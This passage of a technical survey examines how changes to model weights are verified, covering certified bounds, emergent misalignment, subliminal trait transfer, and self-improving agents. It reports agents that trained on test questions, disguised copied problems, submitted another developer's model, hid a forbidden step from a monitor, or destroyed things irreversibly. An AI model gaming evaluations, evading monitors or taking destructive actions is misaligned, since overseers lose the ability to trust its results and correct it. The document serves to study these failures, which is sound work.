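Small ranges for the weights can produce a large range of outputs in a deep network. Take a chain of ten layers with one weight each, so that the output is the input multiplied by all ten weights. If every weight is 1 ± 0.1 and the input is 1, the output can be anything from

$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35\quad\text{to}\quad 1.1^{10}\approx 2.59$$

With 50 layers, the output can be anything from 0.005 to 117. To keep the output of the ten-layer chain between 0.9 and 1.1, each weight has to stay within about 1% of its old value.

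In this chain, some choice of weights produces each extreme, so the spread is not overestimated. In an ordinary network, simple ranges add width beyond the true spread, as they do in input-space verification. Excess width from the early layers does the most harm because it passes through all the later ones. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that in a deep enough network the box can leave the early layers effectively frozen.

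Their experiments reflect this. The more powerful the network, the less of it could change:

| Old task, then new task | Network | Weights that could change |
|---|---|---|
| Two handwritten digits, then two more at a time | Small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer | All |
| Two kinds of object in colour photographs, then two more at a time | ResNet18, a standard image classifier | Only the classifier at the end |
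| Hate speech in one dataset, then in five others | Language models that turn a text into a list of numbers | Only one added linear layer |
| Sentiment of English texts, then of texts in other languages | The same kind of model | Only one added linear layer |

In the test on digits, every weight could change, and the guarantee greatly reduced accuracy. In the hardest version, where the classifier has to choose among all the digits it has seen so far, an ordinary box gave only 20% accuracy on the second pair of digits. Accuracy rose to an average of 73%, with wide variation between runs, when the search could use a little data from the second pair and free only the 17.5% of weights that mattered most for that pair. The guarantee for the first pair remains just as valid, and an agent about to fine-tune itself already has the new data. Training on two tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 for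 the box, compared with 16 seconds without a guarantee.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compared their method on photographs with others that try to limit forgetting but guarantee nothing. When the task was to tell animals from vehicles as new kinds of each appeared, their method consistently produced more accurate classifiers. The minimum accuracy it guaranteed was lower than the accuracy the other methods achieved, as expected of a worst-case figure.

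On hate speech, the certified updates were sometimes slightly less accurate on the new dataset than an ordinary baseline and sometimes as good or better. They also came with useful lower bounds on accuracy for the old dataset. But the updates changed only a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model. For a single linear layer, the interval bounds are exact for every example if each label has its own weights. The results show that the method is practical for such a classifier, but they are weak evidence about fine-tuning the language model itself, where a change in an early layer would have to pass through dozens of others.

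### A ball around safe weights

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, uses a ball in place of a box. Suppose that a controller stays at least a distance *m* from danger in every test scenario. Suppose also that moving its weights by a distance *d* shifts its path by at most *L* times *d*. The number *L* is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast one quantity can change with another. Any controller whose weights lie within

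$$r=\frac{m}{L}$$

of the old ones then shifts its path by less than *m*, so it is also safe in those scenarios. The gate has to calculate only one distance.

Scrivens first tested this on a simulated robot that steers around three obstacles, using a controller with 240 weights. Dividing the margin of 0.326 by the constant of 44.57 gave a radius of 0.0073. The gate accepted all 500 proposed changes, and none was unsafe in simulation. A check took 0.01 milliseconds, compared with 410 milliseconds for a simulation.

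The argument for the ball is correct if *L* is a true upper limit, but 44.57 is an estimate. Scrivens changed the weights in 300 ways, took the largest effect and multiplied it by 2.5. The paper also derives provable limits, and the better one for this controller is about 112, which shrinks the radius to 0.0029. The gap widens quickly as controllers get larger. For a controller with 17,408 weights, the estimated radius is 0.0238 and the provable one is 0.00003, about 800 times smaller. Scrivens claims an unconditional guarantee up to this size, which is fair for the provable ball. But a change as large as that radius, spread evenly across the weights, would move each one by about 0.0000002.

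Scrivens also compares the ball with 18 classifiers trained to predict whether a change is safe, all of which accepted some unsafe changes. However, the classifiers judged random changes of about 0.01 per weight, which adds up to a distance of about 0.155 across 240 weights, or 21 times the radius of the ball. The ball verifier would reject almost every change of that size. It accepted all 500 changes it was given because they were 30 times smaller.

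The paper restates a theorem from a companion paper about classifiers that judge an endless series of changes. The theorem assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap in a certain statistical sense. If a classifier's false acceptance rates then add up to a finite total, its acceptance rates for safe changes do too. Such a classifier can therefore keep its total risk bounded only by eventually accepting almost no changes. But the overlap condition fails whenever some ball that the system might move into contains only safe changes, so the theorem does not apply where the ball verifier works.

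A single ball allows little improvement, so Scrivens chains several together. When the controller nears the edge of a ball, the system simulates it again, measures a new margin and constant, and draws the next ball around the new weights. Over ten balls, the robot's score rose by about 10%. In the run the paper describes in detail, the robot's margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050 as the optimiser pushed it closer to the obstacles.

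On a simulated arm that reaches for a target, the margin grew instead, and Scrivens concludes that improvement made the system safer. But safety in that test meant an average reward of at least −20, so a higher reward counted as safer by definition. Scrivens then added obstacles. Four of five runs had no false acceptances, but in the fifth the gate accepted 6 unsafe changes out of 400, which a valid Lipschitz constant would have prevented.

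### The ball verifier on a language model

Scrivens also applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights. LoRA fine-tuning trained about 1.26 million added weights. The model counted as safe if it passed a test of ten adversarial prompts. Dividing the margin of 1.0 by the estimated constant of 90.59 gives a radius of 0.011.

Of 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball, and the gate accepted them without a test. The other 42 left it, so the system ran the ten prompts again. The model passed each time, and its new weights became the centre of the next ball. By the end, the weights had moved 234 times the radius. The checks took about 21 minutes, compared with about 100 if the system had run the prompts at every step.

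The method skips some tests, but each of the 42 new balls depends on a test of ten prompts, so the chain as a whole is still an empirical gate.

The radius also has a problem, because the margin seems to be the share of prompts that the model passes. With ten prompts, this share moves in jumps of 0.1, and a quantity that jumps has no Lipschitz constant. The constant could instead describe how fast the scores for each possible next word change, but then the margin would have to use the same scores. Scrivens describes the guarantee at this scale as conditional on the estimated constants and considers computing provable ones an open problem. Provable constants would not be enough unless the margin also measured something continuous.

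The result was worse with a longer test of 50 prompts covering five kinds of attack. The ball accepted 151 steps and the system tested the other 49, of which the model failed 20. At the end of the run the model scored 0.98, which would mean that it failed one prompt in 50, and Scrivens lists it as unsafe. Either the ball accepted an unsafe model, or training continued from weights that had failed the test. Either way, the gate did not keep the model safe by its own standard. Scrivens takes the similar acceptance rates, 79% and 75.5%, as evidence that the method works with any safety test. But the ball measures only how far the weights have moved, so its acceptance rate would hardly depend on the content of the prompts.

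### What a certificate would cover for the archive agent

A box could give the archive agent a guarantee if the agent fine-tuned only the last layer of its model. A model that always picks the highest-scoring word piece will repeat a stored answer word for word if, at each position, the next piece of that answer scores higher than every alternative. Interval bounds can establish this for every setting of the last layer within a box, and the bounds are exact for each position when the earlier layers are fixed. With 10,000 fresh questions, the gate could guarantee with 99% confidence that the updated model will repeat at least 90% of its old answers to questions of the same kind.

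This would be a valid proof about a weight change in a large language model, but nobody would install the update based on it, because it doesn't show whether the new answers about tax are right. It would also preserve old mistakes unless someone first removed the wrong answers from the sample.

The same approach could protect the model's refusals of harmful requests, which fine-tuning can weaken. The gate would replace the stored questions with a sample of harmful prompts and require the model to keep refusing nearly all of them. The guarantee would hold only for prompts drawn from the same distribution as the sample, so it would not cover other prompts that an attacker might find.

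## Experiments on what fine-tuning changes beyond its target

A certificate that protects old answers or refusals covers only the behaviour that someone thought to protect. How much this matters depends on what else fine-tuning changes. In several series of experiments, researchers trained models on a narrow task and then measured apparently unrelated behaviour. Some side effects were large, but they varied widely between models and training methods.

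### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security hole. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave false answers to factual questions and offered dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Models trained on secure code for the same requests did not do this. Models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class, did not do it on the same questions either. The effect became known as emergent misalignment, and experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*.

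*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same misalignment in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Reinforcement learning could also cause it when a grader rewarded wrong answers. An agent that trains itself on a score could therefore become misaligned if the score rewards the wrong thing. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that misalignment rose after models learned to reward hack, or get high scores by exploiting flaws in the test.

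Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, made a much broader comparison. They trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets, then tested for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and toxic language, with prompts from outside the training subject. If a model misbehaves at a rate *r* before training and *r*′ afterwards, they calculate

$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

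For example, if deceptive answers rise from 60% to 72%, Δ is 0.12/0.40 = 0.3. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B and had no clear relation to model size. It was near zero for control models, which were trained on good answers to the same prompts.

Both extreme results warrant some caution. The Ministral model also lost almost 7 percentage points on ability tests, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost skill. The Qwen model has an unusual architecture, and the LoRA training may have changed too little of it to have much effect.

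Results also depend on which questions are asked. Studies typically use the eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues introduced, or an extended set of 56. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code or wrong mathematics gave, on average, no misaligned answers to those eight questions. Yet Δ was 0.18 for discrimination after training on insecure code and 0.31 for deception after training on wrong mathematics.

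### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to personas. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into features, and found one feature that is most active on toxic speech by disreputable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. On this account, training on bad advice strengthens a persona that makes bad advice more likely, and the same persona affects answers on other subjects. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models.

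Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this account. In one model, the internal change caused by insecure code had almost nothing in common with the change caused by bad medical advice. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made its answers worse. They found a simpler way to predict harm, using how close a prompt lies to the training data in the original model's internal representation. Closer prompts got more harmful answers after training, and the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, they averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts before calculating the correlation, and single answers are probably harder to predict. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity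 before training could predict its scores afterwards. A developer could use such predictions to choose what to test.

According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, models can learn bad behaviour on a narrow task without it spreading, but the general solution, in which it does spread, is more stable and efficient. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports that training finds the narrow solution only with an extra penalty on changes to the model's output probabilities.

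### Repairs that work, and repairs that hide the problem

Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it further on good examples, four at a time. After 35 steps on secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, with 0.5% misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similarly fast recovery in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, but noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the fast recovery largely disappeared.

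Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem. They asked models the standard questions both as they stood and with a cue that resembled the training data:

| Model and training | Cue | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good chat answers | A code template for the answer | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with good chat answers | The same | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
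| GPT-4.1, 90% insecure code mixed with good chat answers | The same | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | The same | Near zero | 0.4% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for legitimate purposes | A teaching context | Near zero | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | Fishing or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |

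Mixing in good data therefore hid most of the problem from the standard test, while training on 10,000 good examples afterwards removed nearly all of it. Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour look requested. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that inoculation prompting reduced misalignment from reward hacking. But Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts resembling the instruction could bring the bad behaviour back, even when those prompts meant the opposite.

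### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which nothing in the training data looks wrong, whereas a programmer could find the security holes in the code that Betley and colleagues used. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the animal, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student named that animal as its favourite much more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

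van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on three open models with 10,000 lists per trait. When the teacher favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple classifier could barely tell a biased teacher's numbers from ordinary ones. The effect was weaker in a Gemma model and almost absent in Ministral 8B, and for a few animals the preference fell.

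Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity *h* by roughly the same amount whatever the task *x* is. The average shift is a steering vector:

$$v=\mathbb{E}_x\left[h(\text{trait instruction},x)-h(\text{neutral instruction},x)\right]$$

The shift slightly alters which numbers the teacher writes. A student trained to imitate those numbers acquires a similar vector, which also affects its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed *v* from the teacher while it wrote, the preference hardly transferred. The effect of adding *v* directly to a model also predicted which traits would transfer. For four animals, adding it had no effect, and the preferences for those animals did not transfer.

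The same vector has different effects in different models, which explains why transfer works best when teacher and student are copies of the same model. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites work showing a possible exception, in which biases crossed between model families through a dataset of concise answers and no defence reliably detected them in the data.

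Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends on the rank of the LoRA correction, which limits how complex the correction can be. The effect is strongest at a middle rank and disappears when training adjusts all the weights. It also depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before each conversation. One student trained with a ChatGPT system prompt named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that prompt and in 0.9% under Qwen's own. A gate that tested the student only under Qwen's prompt would have missed the preference. The effect remains a concern even if it is an artifact of LoRA, because LoRA is a common way to fine-tune and the one that SIA uses.

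Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether a dangerous trait can pass from a teacher agent to students through filtered training data. They trained the teacher to favour deleting things, had it carry out safe tasks, and removed every record that mentioned deletion or anything like it. Students trained on the remaining records chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When tools really executed, 33.9% of episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4%.

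The results varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% for the same pair of models. Dang and colleagues also trained a control from a teacher that had learned the same tasks in the same format, but with reversible actions. The control showed that part of the increase came from this kind of training in general. That part disappeared once agents could investigate before acting, but the part specific to the deletion habit did not.

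Other experiments tested further ways that traits can pass between models. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that a preference for dolphins passed through faithful paraphrases of ordinary text, even when the text contradicted the preference. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports transfer from a judge that only scored the student's own writing, but no detectable transfer when the judge was a different model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) warns that the student may acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's, so a test for the teacher's trait can miss the transfer.

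*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) objects that existing ways to prevent the transfer require knowing the trait in advance. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, avoid this by penalising any early departure from the original model:

$$\text{loss}=\text{error on the training data}+\lambda(t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_{\text{new}})$$

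The last factor measures how much the probabilities of the next word piece have changed on the training examples. Its weight λ stays constant for the first of three passes through the data and then falls to zero. Across five models that learned mathematics from biased teachers, the average probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 3.3 percentage points with ordinary training and 0.9 with the penalty, while accuracy in mathematics rose by 23.0 and 22.2 points. The penalty is a soft form of requiring the new network to match the old one, and it reduces the side effect but provides no guarantee.

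### Loss of refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken that refusal. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) shows it in Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion weights. Both models complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code, and with more still when the data also included harmful examples.

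*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists some possible reasons why fine-tuning weakens safety: safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer or a small share of the weights, or the new data may resemble the data used in safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites evidence that some harmless examples do more damage than others, partly because of their format. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss of safety as a kind of forgetting and tests methods that, like certified boxes around the weights, are meant to preserve old skills.

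Not every fine-tune on harmless data weakens refusals. The control models that Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers hardly changed on tests that included requests for dangerous content. Their training was fairly gentle, and the good answers may have reinforced safe behaviour in a way that mathematics problems do not. The loss of refusals is a real risk, but its size has to be measured for each model and dataset.

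### Side effects of editing a single fact

A weight edit might seem easier to contain because it targets one fact. When ROME adds the product of its two vectors, *u* and *v*, to a weight matrix *W*, the result for any list of numbers *k* that reaches the matrix becomes

$$(W+uv^{\mathsf T})\,k=Wk+u\,(v\cdot k)$$

The edit leaves the result unchanged only if *v* · *k* is zero. If *v* · *k* for another prompt is a quarter of its value for the target, that prompt's result changes by a quarter as much. The changes from many edits add up.

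*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) describes the usual tests of an edit, which check whether it worked, whether it holds for paraphrases, whether the model can reason with the new fact, and whether unrelated facts stay the same. The last test covers too little to reveal all the side effects. Later studies found that edits can badly damage performance on other tasks, and Yang and colleagues reported that a few edits can make a model collapse.

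Newer editing methods do much less damage. In *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025), editing thousands of facts at once with two established methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, severely reduced performance in mathematics, sentiment classification and simple inference, while the paper's own method kept nearly all of the model's ability after 10,000 edits. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that with its method, perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, increased only from 10.83 after 200 edits to 11.11 after 1,000. Performance also stayed stable on six other kinds of task. These results are averages over chosen benchmarks, so they could hide damage to a particular group of facts.

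### What a specification of the target would have missed

In these experiments, proving that the model met a specification of its target behaviour would not have ruled out the side effect. For the number lists, the specification could require at most ten numbers between 0 and 999 in the right format. The student could meet it for every possible list and still name Trump in 78% of its answers about politicians. For the agents, the specification could require that every safe task in the training set end without a destructive action, but the deletions happened on other tasks. For a fact edit, linear programming might guarantee that the model gives the new answer to each phrasing on a list, but that guarantee would not cover its performance in mathematics.

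A broader specification could have covered some of these effects. A rule against calling a deletion tool unless the user names the item to delete is fairly easy to state, because such calls have a defined format. A limit on how far output probabilities may move over a large region of prompts would catch a new preference for a politician without mentioning politicians. If the region included code templates and teaching contexts, the limit would also catch much of the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found only with cues. Current verifiers cannot prove such a limit for models of this size, but nothing in the experiments suggests that it cannot be written down.

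Misalignment in general is harder to specify. Domingues and colleagues needed a separate scoring guide for each of the eight behaviours, and two other language models to apply the guides. A proof about those models' scores would include any mistakes they made in scoring.

Code can also do harm that its specification does not cover, like the search routine that leaks data through the order of its results. But L3M limits what a new program can reach, so nobody has to list every harm it might do. The nearest equivalent for fine-tuning is a limit on how much the model's answers may change, which also limits how much they can improve.

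## How weight changes are accepted in practice

Developers and agents constantly change the weights of language models, and in the published cases they use test results to decide whether to keep the new weights. The cases differ in who proposes the change, what the tests measure and who controls the tests. Several of the best-known self-improving systems do not change model weights.

### Agents that rewrite the code around a fixed model

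The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) consists of prompts, tools and Python code around commercial language models, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, let it edit all of this code but not the models. After each edit, the new version works through a set of benchmarks and goes into an archive with its results. The version with the highest utility makes the next edit. If *p* is the benchmark score from 0 to 1, *c* the cost per problem in dollars and *t* the time in seconds, the utility is

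$$U=0.5\,p+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right)+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

An agent that runs past 300 seconds loses half of this utility. By this formula, an agent that solved every problem in just under five minutes, at $10 each, would have a utility of about 0.5, and so would an agent that gave up immediately and solved nothing. SICA never drifted that far, but someone has to get the scoring formula right, just as with a specification.

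Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, the share of problems solved rose from 17% to 53% on a 50-problem sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. The rise was uneven, with version 12 solving 44%, version 13 solving 27% and version 14 solving 53%. On a sample this small, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so small improvements are hard to tell from luck.

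Robeyns and colleagues think the agent's fixed weights matter for safety. People can follow its reasoning and actions in a web interface, and another language model checks on it every 30 seconds and can stop a run. They consider this strong protection, partly because it would be difficult, though not impossible, for a model with fixed weights to hide messages in its written reasoning. For systems that also update their weights, they write, "observability mechanisms, on their own, are clearly inadequate". They did not test this, and they call for more research on safety mechanisms. Their argument is about observing a system, so it leaves open whether anyone could prove something about the new weights.

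The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name from Schmidhuber's design but drops the requirement to prove that each change is beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice for changes to an AI system. They give the example of a new testing tool, which might help an agent in one setup and confuse it in another. Although the tool is code and the model that uses it is frozen, they gave up on proving improvement because the benefit depends on what the model does with the tool.

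In each round, an agent from the archive studies its own test logs, proposes a feature and adds it to its code. The new version first attempts 10 coding tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, and the strongest versions go on to 200. A version enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it does not outperform its parent. The agents cannot change the procedure that maintains the archive and selects parents.

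After 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. Two of its ancestors had scored lower than their parents, so requiring a higher score at every step would have eliminated this line. Schmidhuber's theorem would in principle have allowed such steps because it counts the value of later rewrites. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine approximates that value by guiding its search with a measure for an agent's whole line of descendants.

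The improved code also worked with other weights. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of 200 tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, they solved 23.0% and 33.0%. The size of the benefit depended heavily on the model, as their testing tool example suggests, and the researchers could measure that benefit only by running the tasks again.

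Systems that replace proof with statistical evidence can be just as cautious about weights. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) keeps the base model frozen and lets the system change only its harness and the probabilities of picking each of a few short instructions. Because the system has so few numbers to adjust, Sengupta can measure how far each update moves it. Even so, Sengupta left the statistical gate for harness edits out of the main coding experiments because it took too long to run.

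### Models that write their own training data

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, did let a model change its weights. Their system, SEAL, teaches a language model to write useful training data for itself. In one experiment it works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several alternative sets of statements that follow from it.
2. For each set, a program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the statements, using LoRA.
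3. Each updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The set that produced the most accurate copy earns a reward.
5. The model trains on the rewarded sets, so that it writes better ones for the next passage.

After this training, the model's accuracy on the questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and its own statements worked better as training data than statements written by GPT-4.1. In a second experiment, a small Llama model chose how to vary the examples in each visual puzzle and which training settings to use. After updates based on its choices, the model solved the puzzles in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 20% before it had learned to choose. The attempts covered eight puzzles, all of which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings.

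The model proposes updates, and the reward determines which proposals it learns from. The reward depends only on performance on questions about the passage, or on the one puzzle. An update that taught the passage but ruined the model's arithmetic would receive the same reward as one that taught the passage equally well and did no damage.

The model proposes text, which a gate could check. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), which continues this work with a model of 8 billion weights, defines a self-edit as an executable procedure for updating the system. This could in principle be any program, but both projects restrict it to training data and settings, which they pass to a fixed training program. It would be easy to prove that a learning rate stays below a limit or that the data contain no web addresses. But the filtered number lists that gave student models a favourite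 animal or politician would pass most checks of this kind.

### Agents that train other models

A coding agent can also write the whole training program. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents do this. An agent gets a base model, which can continue text but has not been trained as an assistant, along with one graphics processor, internet access and ten hours. It must write code to raise the model's score on one benchmark, for example in mathematics, programming or health advice, and then submit the trained weights. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 tasks.

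In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach programming to a Gemma model with 4 billion weights. The model began at 0% on a sample of the test. The agent found a public dataset and wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test problems. Its first training run used 203,178 examples and hit a time limit after almost six hours, so the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and reached 28.7%. A last run with 30,000 examples brought the score to 37.3%. Nobody had specified what the model should write for programming problems outside the test, because the agent could use the score to choose which weights to submit.

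The best agent in March 2026 averaged 23.2% across the tasks, while the assistant versions trained by the models' own developers averaged 51.1%. By November *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reached 39.0%. It divides the training program into components, such as data preparation and training, with contracts that specify the format of the data passed between them. In each round it changes one component and compares the new model's score with the old one's to identify which changes help. The contracts make the program modular, but they don't make the resulting weights any more modular.

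Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to post-train other models in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*. They recorded frontier models training smaller ones, discarded the sessions that showed cheating or brought no measurable improvement, and fine-tuned a Qwen model on the rest. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0. The researchers therefore used scores to judge both whether the recorded agents had improved the smaller models' weights and whether fine-tuning had improved the new agent's own weights.

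If an agent submits a model that scores lower than the base model, the benchmark gives it the base model's score, as if it had kept the old weights. But this rule protects only the ability that the benchmark measures. One agent raised a Gemma model's score at calling software functions to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own assistant version. Rank and colleagues point out that Google had to train for many abilities at once, including safety, while the agent's model is more specialised. A developer who installed the agent's model for its higher score might lose several of those other abilities.

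The agents may not train on test questions or submit a different model. Checks of the finished weights would miss many violations, because a model that has memorised the answers also scores higher. Another language model therefore reads each agent's scripts and data. In one extended round of tests it raised 23 flags for contamination:

- MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science test as training data and repeated them ten times.
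- Claude Opus 4.6 copied programming problems from the test and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. It had the highest average score of all the agents and also the most flags, 12 in 84 runs.
- Kimi K2.5 wrote training data to match the themes and scoring rules it had found in the evaluation files for health advice. In a separate violation, after several failed training runs, it submitted the developer's finished assistant model as its own.

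The scripts are code and the rules are fairly clear, so part of this check could be formal. A simple program can establish that no training example contains a test question word for word. To catch renamed functions or reworded questions, someone would first have to define how much similarity is too much. Rank and colleagues leave that to the judging model and acknowledge that it may wrongly flag some cases and miss real violations.

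### Automated alignment research

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) use a stricter version of the same arrangement. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, in open models with about 2 to 7 billion weights. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote the program and trained the model for about half an hour.

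Two monitors read the program before training. One, also Claude Opus 4.8, rejects it if it uses benchmark data, a larger model's output or answers from the agent itself. The other compares it with the agent's written description of the method. Approval applies only to that exact program, so any edit requires new approval. The separate program that evaluates the weights does not score a method without approval. This process resembles a formal gate for code, except that it relies on a language model's opinion instead of a proof.

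The evaluator then measures how much of the possible improvement the new weights achieve on each of three to five benchmarks:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{old score}}{1-\text{old score}}$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of the results on each benchmark. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall. This makes it harder to pass by fixing one narrow form of a problem. When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

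The evaluator also tests general knowledge, mathematics and the ability to follow instructions. It disqualifies a method if, on any of these tests, the new model's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below the old model's. This rule is lenient. On a test with 500 questions and a score near 60%, each interval extends about 4 points either way, so the score could fall by 8 points without disqualifying the method.

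A method can also score highly by luck. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each kind of misbehaviour. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a typical random error of 2 points, the best would look about 5 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. On that benchmark, the method with the highest visible score beat the untrained model for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. They also ran conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and the chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost all of them.

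In 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs, monitoring found that agents had cheated to try to get past the gate. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score, some used training data that imitated the benchmark, and some hid a forbidden step from the monitor. Resubmission works against any gate that tests repeatedly without adjusting for the number of attempts. The Statistical Gödel Machine's fixed allowance for error addresses this problem.

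In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 fine-tuned an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The fine-tuned model came close to the released model's alignment scores, but only for the ten kinds of misbehaviour in the study. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that if developers relied on such work more widely, they could wrongly believe that they had aligned the next model, because the research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. This is most likely for tasks whose results are hard to judge, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose problems with established benchmarks.

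### Decisions at the laboratories

AI systems now do much of the work on new models at the large companies, while people remain in charge. According to Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement* (2026), Anthropic estimated in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. The company uses "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

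Companies present finished models by citing test scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the world's most intelligent and aligned, and reports scores such as 98% on very hard mathematics problems and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. These scores do not show how OpenAI decided to release the model.

Companies' published safety frameworks also base such decisions on measurement. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability in areas such as biology and hacking. An internal group reviews the results and the safeguards, and the company's leaders make the decision. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follow a similar pattern, and none of the three frameworks requires a proof about a model's weights.

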